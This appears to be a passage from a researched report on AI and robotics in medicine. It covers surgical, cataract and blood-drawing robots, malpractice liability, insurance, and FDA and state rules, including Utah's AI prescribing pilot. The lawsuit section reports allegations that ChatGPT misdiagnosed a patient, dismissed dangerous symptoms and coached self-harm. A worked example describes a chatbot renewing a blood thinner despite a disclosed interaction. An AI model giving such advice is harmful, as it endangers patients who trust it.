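Yee and colleagues also compared 31 designs in a simulator and found that copying the surgeon's recorded movements more accurately did not make a design safer. In one series of designs, the copying error fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, while the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously at its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Each design had only 16 runs, but the trend is strong enough to rule out judging a surgical robot by its score on recordings. Training first on dead rabbits gave almost no benefit once the team had all the live recordings, so progress depends on recordings from living bodies. These could become plentiful,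 because surgeons still do most keyhole operations with hand-held instruments that could carry the sensors.

Movement inside the body remains hard for surgical robots to handle. In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), a surgeon at a console controlled humanoid robots that removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. The pigs' breathing and a slight drift of the robots' bases kept shifting the points where the instruments entered the body. Breathing causes the same trouble in chest surgery, where surgeons work next to vessels whose rupture can kill within minutes. Tumours add another problem because nobody can see their edges directly. According to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), robots had removed a whole tumour-like mass in only three earlier studies, the first of which used rubber tumours in silicone pads.

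Holding the camera is an easier job, and robots do it well. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that steered the camera through complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects, with a better view and lower reported workload than with a human assistant. A surgeon still performed the operations.

### First operations on people

Eye surgery is further along, probably because the surgeon can image almost the whole field. Krader reports in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* that Uday Devgan carried out ten cataract operations with a Horizon Surgical Systems robot in October 2025. Devgan controlled the robot throughout five operations and only supervised it for parts of the other five. He reported no complications, but ten patients without a comparison group are too few to judge safety. Nathan (2026), in *A Moment Years in the Making*, describes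 ForSight Robotics' cataract operation in Manila as the first fully robot-assisted one, but a surgeon guided the robot through it.

### Procedures closer to routine use

On 19 August 2026 the FDA authorised the Aletta, the first robot in the United States that draws blood from the arm without hands-on help. The robot uses near-infrared light and ultrasound to locate a vein and distinguish it from an artery. It then ties the tourniquet, inserts the needle, changes the tubes and puts on the bandage. It doesn't attempt the draw if it finds no suitable vein, and the needle detaches if the patient moves too much. One phlebotomist (a technician who draws blood) can oversee three machines, according to the FDA (2026).

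In a trial of 1,633 patients at three Dutch outpatient departments, the Aletta blood-drawing robot succeeded at the first attempt in 94.5% of cases where it found a suitable vein, the trade magazine CLP reports. Adverse events occurred in 0.6% of cases, all of them mild. Staff at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago succeed at the first attempt about 92% of the time, according to Albert in CAP Today. The comparison favours the robot because its rate excludes patients in whom it found no suitable vein. If, hypothetically, those were 5% of patients, its first-attempt success rate across all patients would be about 90%.

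A blood-drawing robot in a Shanghai hospital had a similar success rate, 94.3% among 6,255 patients, according to *Intelligent blood collection robot*. These machines do well at a common and fairly delicate task, but they save technicians' time and very little of physicians' time.

Other procedures are at different stages:

- **Ultrasound scanning.** *A Robotic Ultrasound System for Automated Abdominal Aorta Screening* tested a robot that sweeps the probe, picks the best image and measures the aorta, the body's main artery. Its measurements were mostly within accepted tolerances, but all ten volunteers were healthy and nine were under 31, whereas the dangerous swellings it looks for mostly affect older people. Another robot captured usable images of the neck arteries in 86.1% of attempts, so about one scan in seven would need a person.
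- **Dental implants.** *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a robot that plans each implant's position from a scan, tracks small head movements with infrared cameras, drills the hole and places the implant. Jawbone, like the knee, keeps its shape.
- **Radiotherapy.** Software can outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan and propose how to aim the beams, and the machine delivers the dose. The physician's part is mostly to decide on the treatment and approve the plan, which makes this closer to the thinking tasks in the JAMA essay than to surgery.
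- **Anaesthetic dosing.** A machine can adjust a sedative to the patient's responses much as an insulin pump adjusts insulin to blood glucose. The FDA approved one for routine colonoscopies, Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys, in 2013, and the company stopped selling it in 2016 after poor sales. Choosing the dose is also only part of the job, because somebody has to be able to open the airway if the patient stops breathing.

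### Physical examination

Devices already provide much of the information that physicians once got by touching and listening to patients. Patients can measure their own blood pressure, oxygen level and heart rhythm at home, and clinic staff can take the retinal photographs that IDx-DR analyzes. Access to such data would remove part of the disadvantage that AMIE had in Boston.

Neurologists already examine stroke patients by video while a nurse at the bedside lifts the affected arm and touches it with a pin. An AI could direct the nurse in the same way if it knew what to ask for next. There is good evidence that software can guide nurses through a narrower task. In a 2021 study by Narang and colleagues, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned the hearts of 240 patients while software told them how to move the probe. Cardiologists judged the images good enough to assess the size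 and function of the heart's main pumping chamber in 98.8% of patients.

Other parts of the physical examination require trained touch. A surgeon who presses on a painful belly feels whether the muscles tighten, and no home device measures that. Internal examinations, and judging whether a lump is fixed to the tissue beneath it, also depend on touch. Nurses can learn these skills, and some nurse practitioners already have them, so they are a better argument for needing a person than for needing a physician. An examiner also notices things nobody asked about, such as bruises on a patient who came about a cough, and an AI that directs a nurse from a list would have to rely on the nurse to mention them.

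### Forecasts and the time each step takes

Elon Musk wrote on X in April 2025 that robots would surpass good surgeons within a few years and the best ones within about five. Such claims are common enough that Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid on a much simpler job in *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*. A person remotely controlled the robot as it held the camera during an operation on a cadaver.

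Devgan is "100% certain" of seeing an autonomous robot outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons before retiring. Devgan gives no date and expects a surgeon to supervise every operation, perhaps from thousands of miles away.

Earlier devices give some idea of the pace. The dates for the blood-drawing robot come from the FDA and Deswal (2024), *Vitestro's robotic blood drawing device meets trial endpoints*. The cataract robot's history comes from UCLA, where researchers developed it.

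| Device | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-drawing robot | Success in its main trial, May 2024 | FDA authorisation, August 2026 | 27 months |
| Cataract robot | Start of research | First patients, October 2025 | More than 10 years |
| Intestine-stitching robot | First live pigs, 2016 | Keyhole surgery in live pigs, 2022 | 6 years |
| Prostate-cutting robots | First robot, 1991 | FDA clearance of AquaBeam, 2017 | 26 years |

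The two prostate robots are different machines, and imitation learning may make the older timings too pessimistic. Little more than a year separated Johns Hopkins' bench experiment from the Korean experiment in rabbits, although different teams did them. The later steps depend less on software, because researchers can't count complications until patients have had time to heal.

A robot that performs a whole gallbladder removal under supervision could go on sale to hospitals in spring 2032 if a team began operating on people with it in January 2027. This assumes 18 months for the first patients, another 18 for a larger trial, and 27 for authorisation, as with the blood-drawing robot. The starting date is optimistic, since neither the Johns Hopkins robot nor the Korean one has done a complete operation. A company could bring a robot to market sooner by adding one automated step, such as stitching,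 to a robot that surgeons already use. Such robots may well be on sale by 2030, but they would make surgeons faster or more consistent without replacing them.

### How many physicians this decides

The United States had roughly 105,000 surgeons, including eye surgeons, in the early 2020s, according to rounded counts from the Association of American Medical Colleges. It also had about 42,000 obstetrician-gynaecologists, 42,000 anaesthesiologists and 16,000 gastroenterologists, who spend much of their time on colonoscopies and similar procedures. Together, these groups made up around 205,000 of some 950,000 active physicians, or 22%.

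If those posts are safe until after 2030, AI can still take over most physicians' posts, but it would need nearly two thirds of the others (50 ÷ 78 = 64%), which is much harder than taking half. The hands-on work of family doctors and hospital physicians raises the share needed further, unless nurses can do that work under AI direction.

The 22% is not entirely secure either. Surgeons spend many hours deciding whether to operate and following patients up, and AI could do some of that. If one surgeon could supervise three robots, as one phlebotomist does, hospitals would need fewer surgeons, though a surgeon would still be responsible for each patient. Nobody has yet shown that one surgeon can safely supervise several robots at once, and the Korean robot needed its surgeon throughout.

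A decisive trial would randomly assign patients who need their gallbladder removed to a supervised robot or a surgeon, at several hospitals, and include people with inflamed or unusual anatomy. Researchers would count bile duct injuries, bleeding and repeat operations over several months, and how often the supervising surgeon had to take over. To rule out a rise in bile duct injuries from 0.4% to 0.8%, they would need about 3,900 patients in each group. If the robot caused no more injuries than surgeons did and the supervising surgeon almost never had to take over, that would suggest the exemption for procedures is temporary. For physical examination, the equivalent trial would have a nurse under AI direction and a physician examine the same patients separately, and would compare how many serious conditions each missed.

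## Who is liable when AI harms a patient

People who expect slow adoption think hospitals will hold off on using autonomous AI until they know who is liable for its mistakes. The AMA wants a physician to be responsible for each decision. Emanuel and his colleagues accept that liability is unsettled, but their forecast is about which care is best, so it could be right no matter who is liable.

Michelle Mello of Stanford said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not decided whether the company behind a prescribing AI is responsible for its errors, mostly because no one had asked them to. Under existing law, an injured patient can still sue several people, and at least one company already insures an AI that works without a clinician. Unsettled liability therefore seems to deter hospitals and physicians more than companies with a narrow, well-tested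 product.

### What a patient has to prove

Malpractice is a form of negligence. According to Price and colleagues (2024), in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, an American patient has to show that four things are more likely than not:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the patient care, as a physician does to anyone he or she treats.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent physician in the same specialty would have done with the resources available. A bad result is not enough.
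- **Causation.** The breach caused the injury.
- **Damage.** The patient was actually hurt.

Suppose a woman on apixaban starts taking naproxen, a painkiller that makes serious bleeding more likely. She mentions the naproxen when she asks a chatbot to renew her apixaban, and the chatbot renews it for 90 days anyway. Three weeks later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

Breach is fairly easy to show, because a competent prescriber would have warned her about the naproxen. Causation is harder, because apixaban can cause bleeding by itself. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people like her bleed seriously on apixaban alone and 25 in 1,000 on both drugs (invented figures). Then 15 of the 25 would not have bled without the naproxen, so the chance that it caused her bleed is 60%. If only 18 in 1,000 bled on both drugs, the chance would be 8 in 18, or 44%, and she would probably lose, even though the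 AI had made the same mistake. She also has to show that she would have stopped the naproxen if someone had warned her.

### The same mistake under three arrangements

Whom she can sue depends on when a physician looked at the renewal, if one did.

| Arrangement | Main defendant | Theory | What she must prove, besides causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician approved it | The physician and the physician's employer | Malpractice, for which the employer is also liable | A competent physician would have stopped the renewal |
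| A physician audits a sample | The clinic or company that runs the service | Its own negligence in choosing or monitoring the AI, or a defective product | A careful clinic would not have relied on this AI, or the software was defective |
| No physician is involved | The company | A defective product, or negligence | The software was defective, or the company built or tested it carelessly |

If a physician approved the renewal, the patient has a strong case against the physician, because the request listed the naproxen. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence. Many hospital physicians are independent contractors, but a hospital that presented one as its own may still have to pay. The software company is harder to hold liable. Most courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to clinical software, reasoning that it only advises a physician, who makes the decision.

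An auditing physician may never have opened her request. She could sue the physician whose licence the prescription was issued under, but she would struggle to show that this physician was careless. Her better argument is that the clinic chose the AI without checking it properly, or ignored earlier audits that had found similar mistakes. Hospitals already have a duty to review physicians' competence before taking them on and periodically afterwards, and Price and colleagues think a plaintiff might extend this duty to software. But they doubt that courts would make hospitals supervise each AI recommendation as it is made.

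The courts' reason for sparing software companies disappears when no physician is involved. Product liability is usually strict, so she would not have to prove carelessness, only that the product had a defect that injured her. The company would reply that its AI misses fewer interactions than physicians do, and that one miss does not make it defective. She could answer that a simple rule would have prevented the bleed, and cite the May proposal by Utah's AI office that Doctronic's software ask about new painkillers before renewing a blood thinner.

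A federal court in Florida has moved slightly toward her position. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the court found in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025 that the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that a companion chatbot was a product, and it rejected the argument that the chatbot was merely a service. This was an early ruling on whether the case could proceed, and the chatbot was not medical.

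Federal approval of an AI device could block an injured patient's claim. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval, the strictest kind, shields a device from state-law claims about its safety. Almost all AI devices have come through an easier route that gives little protection from such claims. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service by any route.

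Under English law, too, patients can sue only people and companies. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that AI has no legal personality, so a clinician who relies on a chatbot remains responsible. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but has since withdrawn it.

### The physician who signs everything

Suppose a physician approves 200 renewals a day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each, and works 250 days a year. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 renewals, the physician will see 50 unsafe ones a year. If the physician catches half of them, and one in 25 of the rest causes a serious injury, about one patient a year will be badly hurt by a renewal with this physician's name on it. (The rates are invented.)

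A jury would see the request that mentioned naproxen but not the other 199 from that day. The standard of care takes some account of resources, so the physician could argue that nobody does better in 2.4 minutes per request. But the physician agreed to approve renewals at that speed, and the clinic that set it may have a better lawyer. Lawyers writing for Mondaq about the British statement say that policy must protect doctors from "impossible situations" in which they lack the time or knowledge to assess the tools.

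LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 American prescribers to divide responsibility in a case where an AI's new prescription had caused a serious reaction. In every version of the case, the prescribers held the organisations that built, cleared and deployed the AI more responsible than the clinician and the patient. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had reviewed the case and agreed. Prescribers seem willing to accept responsibility for judgments they actually made. "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated," one wrote. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and their views on fairness do not bind courts.

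### When ignoring the AI becomes the mistake

Under current law, a physician who gives the usual treatment is rarely liable, even if the AI correctly recommended something else. A physician who follows an AI's recommendation to give an unusual treatment is probably liable if it harms the patient. Price and colleagues conclude that physicians have an incentive to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

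This could reverse, because the standard of care depends on what competent physicians do. If most of them start checking renewals with AI, and specialist societies recommend it, a physician who renews apixaban without AI and misses the naproxen will have to explain why. The change would probably be slow, because courts usually protect a physician who follows the practice of a respectable minority, even if that practice is old-fashioned.

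Jurors may be more willing than courts to excuse physicians who follow AI advice. Tobia and colleagues gave 2,000 people cases in which a patient was injured. Participants typically did not think a physician who followed an AI's unusual advice should be liable, but they were more ambivalent about physicians who rejected it.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that better average accuracy should not by itself oblige a doctor to follow a machine. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logically defensible. Berz thinks a duty to rely on AI should arise only when an institution has endorsed the system and the doctor can understand its output well enough to judge it. One reason is that a system that is accurate on average can still systematically harm minority groups.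 Berz's objection to a broader duty is strong for an opaque diagnosis but weaker for a drug interaction, which a doctor can look up.

If the standard did reverse, a physician's review would lose much of its value. Physicians would approve almost everything, because wrongly overruling the AI would be hard to defend, while approving its mistakes would be normal practice. This would strengthen Emanuel and his co-authors' case for dropping the review.

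### Terms in Utah and in insurance policies

Under Doctronic's agreement with Utah, patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have, and the company must cover any claims against the state offices. The agreement does not require insurance or restitution to users, although Utah law allows such agreements to include restitution, according to National Law Review.

Company officials told Medical Economics (2026) that the company has bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI. But its terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarizes an article by Mello. The State of Utah later listed new terms "to clarify liability" among the changes to the pilot. American courts have often refused to enforce waivers for negligent medical care, so the disclaimer might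 not have been enforceable, but it could still have discouraged patients from suing.

Insurers for physicians differ in how they treat AI. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, helps members only if a human remains the decision-maker, and it excludes fully autonomous systems and product defects, according to its *New position* (2025). A physician who approved every renewal would be covered, but one who audited a sample probably would not be, at least for the renewals nobody opened. The chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, an American insurer, said in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that the company had no AI exclusion in October 2025 and would still defend a physician if AI had played a part.

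Trade publications disagree about how widely insurers exclude AI claims from organisations' policies. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) reports that cyber, professional and general liability insurers are rapidly excluding claims that arise from "autonomous decision-making systems". According to Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?*, professional and cyber policies have no AI exclusions, and only some general liability insurers have begun to add them. A hospital could hold several policies and none might pay. In *Mind the AI 'stack gap', Tego CEO warns*, Eric Lowenstein describes a malpractice insurer that blames the AI, a cyber insurer that sees no breach, and a software company's insurer that excludes bodily injury. Lowenstein's company underwrites medical indemnity insurance, so it gains if hospitals worry about gaps in their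 cover.

### Lawsuits over chatbots' medical advice

The cases now reaching court mostly concern general chatbots, which operate without a physician. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI in California in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, diagnosed him with a nervous-system disorder and encouraged him to stay in a recliner and move little. It allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was not dangerous, hours before blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him in July 2025. Winters accuses OpenAI of selling a defective product and practising medicine without authorisation.

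These are allegations, and OpenAI may contest elements of the negligence claim. According to the complaint, his doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clots, which supports causation. The complaint also mentions relatives who urged him to seek care, so OpenAI could argue that he made his own choice. Winters already argues that the chatbot's manner made him dependent on it.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Florida made similar allegations about medical advice in June, in a suit that also includes product liability and negligence claims, according to Bloomberg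 Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

The eight states are using consumer protection law, which generally depends on whether a company misled the public, so they don't need to prove that a particular answer injured a patient. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards with experts' help. It wants states to write policies for the whole industry. The reply is mainly about young people and barely addresses medical advice. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that some or all of the alleged incidents may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August.

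### Paying for a mistake and answering for it

Liability determines who pays, while accountability concerns who has to explain the mistake, who can be disciplined for it and who can stop it from happening again. An insurer can pay the woman on apixaban without anyone telling her what went wrong, and a licensing board can suspend a physician without the patient receiving any money.

A physician who approves renewals can be made to explain their decisions and can lose their licence, but only the company can fix the software. It can do so for every patient at once, but it has no medical licence to suspend. Utah's closest equivalent is its power to end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

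The agreement has other consequences for accountability:

- The licensing division will not discipline a physician who is merely the named prescriber on the AI's renewals and has no direct contact with the patient. The physician can still be sued.
- The company must log every decision the AI makes and keep it available for review.
- The AI is exempt from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

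The exemption could make it harder for the woman to discover that she had mentioned naproxen and the AI had ignored it. A lawyer could demand the log, but she would first need a reason to hire one. Berz argues that when a defendant fails to keep or disclose information under its control, English courts may draw conclusions against it. If Utah courts did the same, Doctronic would have a strong reason to keep good logs.

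### Whether a company can insure against the risk

Liability has not blocked autonomous AI in at least one clear case. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the retinal-screening software IDx-DR, carries malpractice insurance for it and accepts liability for injuries it causes. The software does one task, and its error rate is known from its trial.

Insuring an AI based on its measured error rate is reasonable, because one AI makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, while a physician's error rate is rarely known. Lloyd's of London has partnered with the startup Armilla on a warranty product for AI that underperforms, according to GARP (2025). But showing that the error rate is low enough can take many cases. Suppose Doctronic spent $1 of its $4 prescription renewal fee on insurance and a serious claim cost $400,000 (the $1 and $400,000 are invented figures). The insurer would break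 even at one paid claim in 400,000 renewals. If only one in 20 seriously harmed patients received a payment, it would break even when the AI seriously harmed one patient in 20,000. To rule out a higher rate, the company would need about 60,000 renewals without such an error, far more than the 1,250 in the pilot's first two phases.

The risk is harder to price because a software fault can injure many patients in the same month, so claims may arrive together, and because an update can make the old error rate a poor guide. The calculation also depends on most injured patients never claiming, so affordable insurance would not prove that the AI was safe.

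AI can increase a hospital's liability even when it reduces injuries. In an example from Price and colleagues, physicians, hospitals and developers share liability equally for 150 injuries, or 50 each. AI then shifts the physicians' share to the hospital. If AI cuts injuries by 60%, to 60, the hospital is liable for 40, fewer than before. If it cuts them by 40%, to 90, the hospital is liable for 60 and has a reason to refuse the AI, although 60 fewer patients are hurt. AI has to halve injuries for the hospital to break even. Liability can therefore delay the adoption of an AI that is clearly better than physicians, as the slow-adoption forecast predicts.

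### What would settle it

The best test of whether liability holds back autonomous AI is whether insurers will cover AI that acts without a physician's approval, and at what price. Several unrelated insurers would have to offer hospitals this cover for one task, such as prescription renewals, after seeing claims from at least 60,000 cases that no physician reviewed. If the premium cost less than the physician time saved and hospitals then adopted the AI, liability would have been a temporary obstacle. If hospitals still held off at that price, something else would be stopping them. If insurers refused, or charged more than the saving, those who expect slow adoption would be right that liability holds autonomous AI back.

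## Licences, device approval and payment

People who expect slow adoption think licensing, device and payment rules will hold AI back long after it can do the work. The AMA wants those rules to keep a physician in charge and opposes licensing AI as a physician. Emanuel accepts that the rules are not ready, which affects when patients could get AI care but not whether that care would be better.

AI that treats Americans without a clinician must meet three requirements. State law must let it do work otherwise reserved for licensed people. Federal law must allow the software on the market and let pharmacies fill its prescriptions. Someone must also be able to pay for it. No system built on generative AI meets all three requirements, though Utah has set aside some of its own rules and federal agencies are experimenting with the other requirements.

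### Who may practise medicine

Every state has a medical practice act, which typically defines medicine as diagnosing, treating or prescribing for a disease and makes it an offence to do any of these without a licence. Other professions have a narrower scope of practice, the set of acts their licence allows. Pharmacists, for example, can dispense refills but generally cannot renew a prescription that has run out, according to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute. Physicians usually earn nothing for a renewal that a patient requests by email, so few would lose income if AI took over that task.

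Most practice acts assume that the licence holder is human, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles. Some states have begun to make this explicit. Since January 2026 Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title. California forbids AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence. These laws protect titles, so an AI could still do much of the same work under another name. Illinois went further in 2025 and barred AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own. State rules now differ on chatbot disclosures, note-taking software and mental health, according to *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026).

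Utah's regulatory sandbox does not change the practice act. The state promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. Officials could therefore open the pilot without a vote on each company, and they can close it the same way. In October the state added Nolla, August AI and Expect Fitness, whose software will design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for women. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

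The promise has no force outside Utah. If a patient renews a blood pressure drug through Doctronic and then spends the winter in Arizona, a pharmacist there has to decide whether the renewal is valid under Arizona law. Quarles lists this among the questions that most states have not answered. Pharmacists share responsibility for the prescriptions they fill, so the safe choice is to refuse.

### What a state cannot waive

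Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive or modify state requirements "but not federal ones". For Nolla's acne service, she would ask whether the software is a medical device, whether it needed the FDA's permission before launch, and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, said in the same article that the pilot maintains rigorous oversight and safety. His statement doesn't address her questions, since a careful pilot can still lack a federal permission it needs.

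Eric Bressman, a physician and health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a broader case against Utah's approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). Bressman accepts that refilling a stable patient's medicine is low-risk and well suited to automation, but objects that Utah has given a machine an authority that people earn through years of training, tests and supervision. In Bressman's account, companies propose their own benchmarks, persuade officials that these are good enough, and study the results after launch.

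Bressman compares this with American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed how badly many medical schools trained their students and prompted national standards.

Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing belongs to the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. They are right about prescribing, but the software could still be a device under the FDA's authority, just as the FDA regulates scalpels even though states license surgeons. Bressman thinks the refill service meets the FDA's own definition of a device. By April 2026 the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot, and Doctronic said it had not been in contact with the agency.

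The criticism of home-made benchmarks is partly fair. Doctronic's signed agreement doesn't set how often the AI must agree with physicians, although the two later agreements do. But the state published its early results and has begun an independent evaluation, which is more than most clinics do for their own refills. Bressman does not mention that the Flexner reforms closed many schools, including five of the seven that trained Black doctors, and left some communities with fewer physicians. Strict national standards for AI could likewise delay care for people who have no doctor now.

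### When software counts as a device

Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a guideline.
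- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA relaxed its reading of the third condition in January 2026. Software that meets the other conditions may now offer a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, whereas the agency had previously expected a list of options. Applied to systems like those in earlier sections, the conditions give roughly these results:

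| Software | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, which reads photographs of the retina | No | It analyses images |
| An LLM that gives a physician possible diagnoses and its sources | Probably | The physician can check the reasoning |
| An AI whose renewals a physician approves first | Arguably | It depends on whether the physician can see why the AI recommended each one |
| An AI that renews prescriptions without prior approval | No | The decision takes effect before any professional sees it |

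A company can sell an LLM without FDA review if it advises physicians, but needs authorisation if the same LLM acts alone. This gives companies a reason to keep a physician in the loop even if the physician's review makes the decisions worse. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

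General chatbots escape device approval because their makers don't present them as medical products. A service that renews 190 listed drugs may therefore need permission, while a chatbot that advises anyone about any symptom does not. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

The FDA has already authorised machines that act without a clinician's approval, among them IDx-DR, automated insulin pumps and the blood-drawing robot. Each does one job that a trial can measure. The agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. It has given "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed review, to a few generative tools, including some that draft reports on chest X-rays.

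### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, presenting it as the start of a public process (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes grading each function on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the scale of independence as running from neutral information, through advice to take a particular action and then supervised action, to fully autonomous action.

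For the patient on apixaban, a leaflet-style answer about the drug would rank low on the first scale, advice to stop taking it for a week would rank higher, and renewing the prescription without a physician's approval would rank highest. On the second scale, a wrong answer about apixaban would rank far above a wrong answer about an acne cream.

The FDA paper doesn't specify how much evidence each combination would require, or which functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the paper, the FDA does ask whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is worth considering because, by the rule of three, a trial of 1,000 patients without a serious event cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%, and only wide use would reveal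 anything rarer. But monitoring detects only the harm that somebody traces back to the software.

Many companies build products on another firm's LLM, which that firm may update at any time. The FDA would evaluate the finished product and hold its maker responsible. The agency suggests that LLM developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for product makers to cite. It also asks how a product maker would detect and respond to an update. Such updates are behind Mello's worry that an approved system can change with little scrutiny.

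The paper is not guidance, and guidance could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and finished its guidance on planned software updates in December 2024. If guidance on generative AI takes as long, it will be finished in about 2032. However, in 2020, years before it finished the guidance on updates, the agency authorised its first device with a plan for future updates. A company willing to go first could likewise get a generative AI device authorised before the guidance is finished, and set the precedent.

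The FDA had received hundreds of comments by November (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce likes the two scales but warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

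### H.R. 238

Federal drug law also bars pharmacies from dispensing a prescription drug without an order from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. In Utah every renewal goes out under a physician's licence, so the state can argue that a licensed practitioner prescribed it. That argument is convincing while the physician approves each renewal, but nobody has tested whether it holds for one the physician never saw.

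H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI itself count as the prescribing practitioner if the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology and the state has authorised it to prescribe the drug. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, where it remained in April 2026. Schweikert's similar 2023 bill died in committee, and this one will lapse too unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

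Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, called the bill premature in ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), though he expected AI prescribing to come eventually and thought it could be good if well tested and regulated. The bill does not say which drugs AI could prescribe, in what settings, or whether a physician would review the prescriptions. It leaves those details to the FDA and the states, which could set them drug by drug.

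The bill would not legalise Utah's pilots as they stand. Doctronic has no FDA authorisation, and because it works under an agreement with a state agency, Utah would probably also have to pass a law naming AI as a prescriber. In practice, the bill would remove doubt for a company that already had FDA authorisation and operated in a state whose law allowed AI to prescribe.

### Licensing the AI itself

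Several physicians would rather license AI much as states license people. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing framework in JAMA in May 2026, although Wachter and Emanuel disagree about supervision. A licence could limit AI to supervised practice, which would fit Wachter's forecast, or allow independent practice, which would fit Emanuel's.

The FDA's paper cites two recent studies which conclude that generative AI is too broad, adaptive and opaque for the existing device rules, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The studies propose rules modelled on a physician's career. For an AI that manages blood thinners, the stages might look like this:

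1. **Training.** The regulator defines what the system must be able to do, such as recognising when a patient's kidneys are too weak for the usual dose.
2. **Examination.** The system takes tests that its developer has not seen.
3. **Supervised practice.** Physicians check its decisions on real patients, as they do in the first phase of the Utah pilots.
4. **Periodic re-evaluation.** It takes the tests again at intervals, and ideally after each major update.
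5. **Public reporting.** Patients and hospitals can see its results and its failures.

Bressman also favours licensing. LLMs now pass board-style examinations easily, so Bressman would instead test for faults peculiar to LLMs, such as inventing facts, agreeing too readily with the user, and giving different answers to the same question. In the apixaban case, a tester could pose as a patient who insists that a new painkiller is harmless and see whether the system agrees. Bressman would have one national authority issue the licences, since every state now accepts much the same training and examinations for physicians.

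The FDA calls its version a competency-based approach, which would combine benchmarks with confirmation in patients. Some legal experts doubt that the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The agency's paper does not settle that question. State medical boards have authority over the practice of medicine but little ability to test software, so the FDA and the boards would probably have to cooperate.

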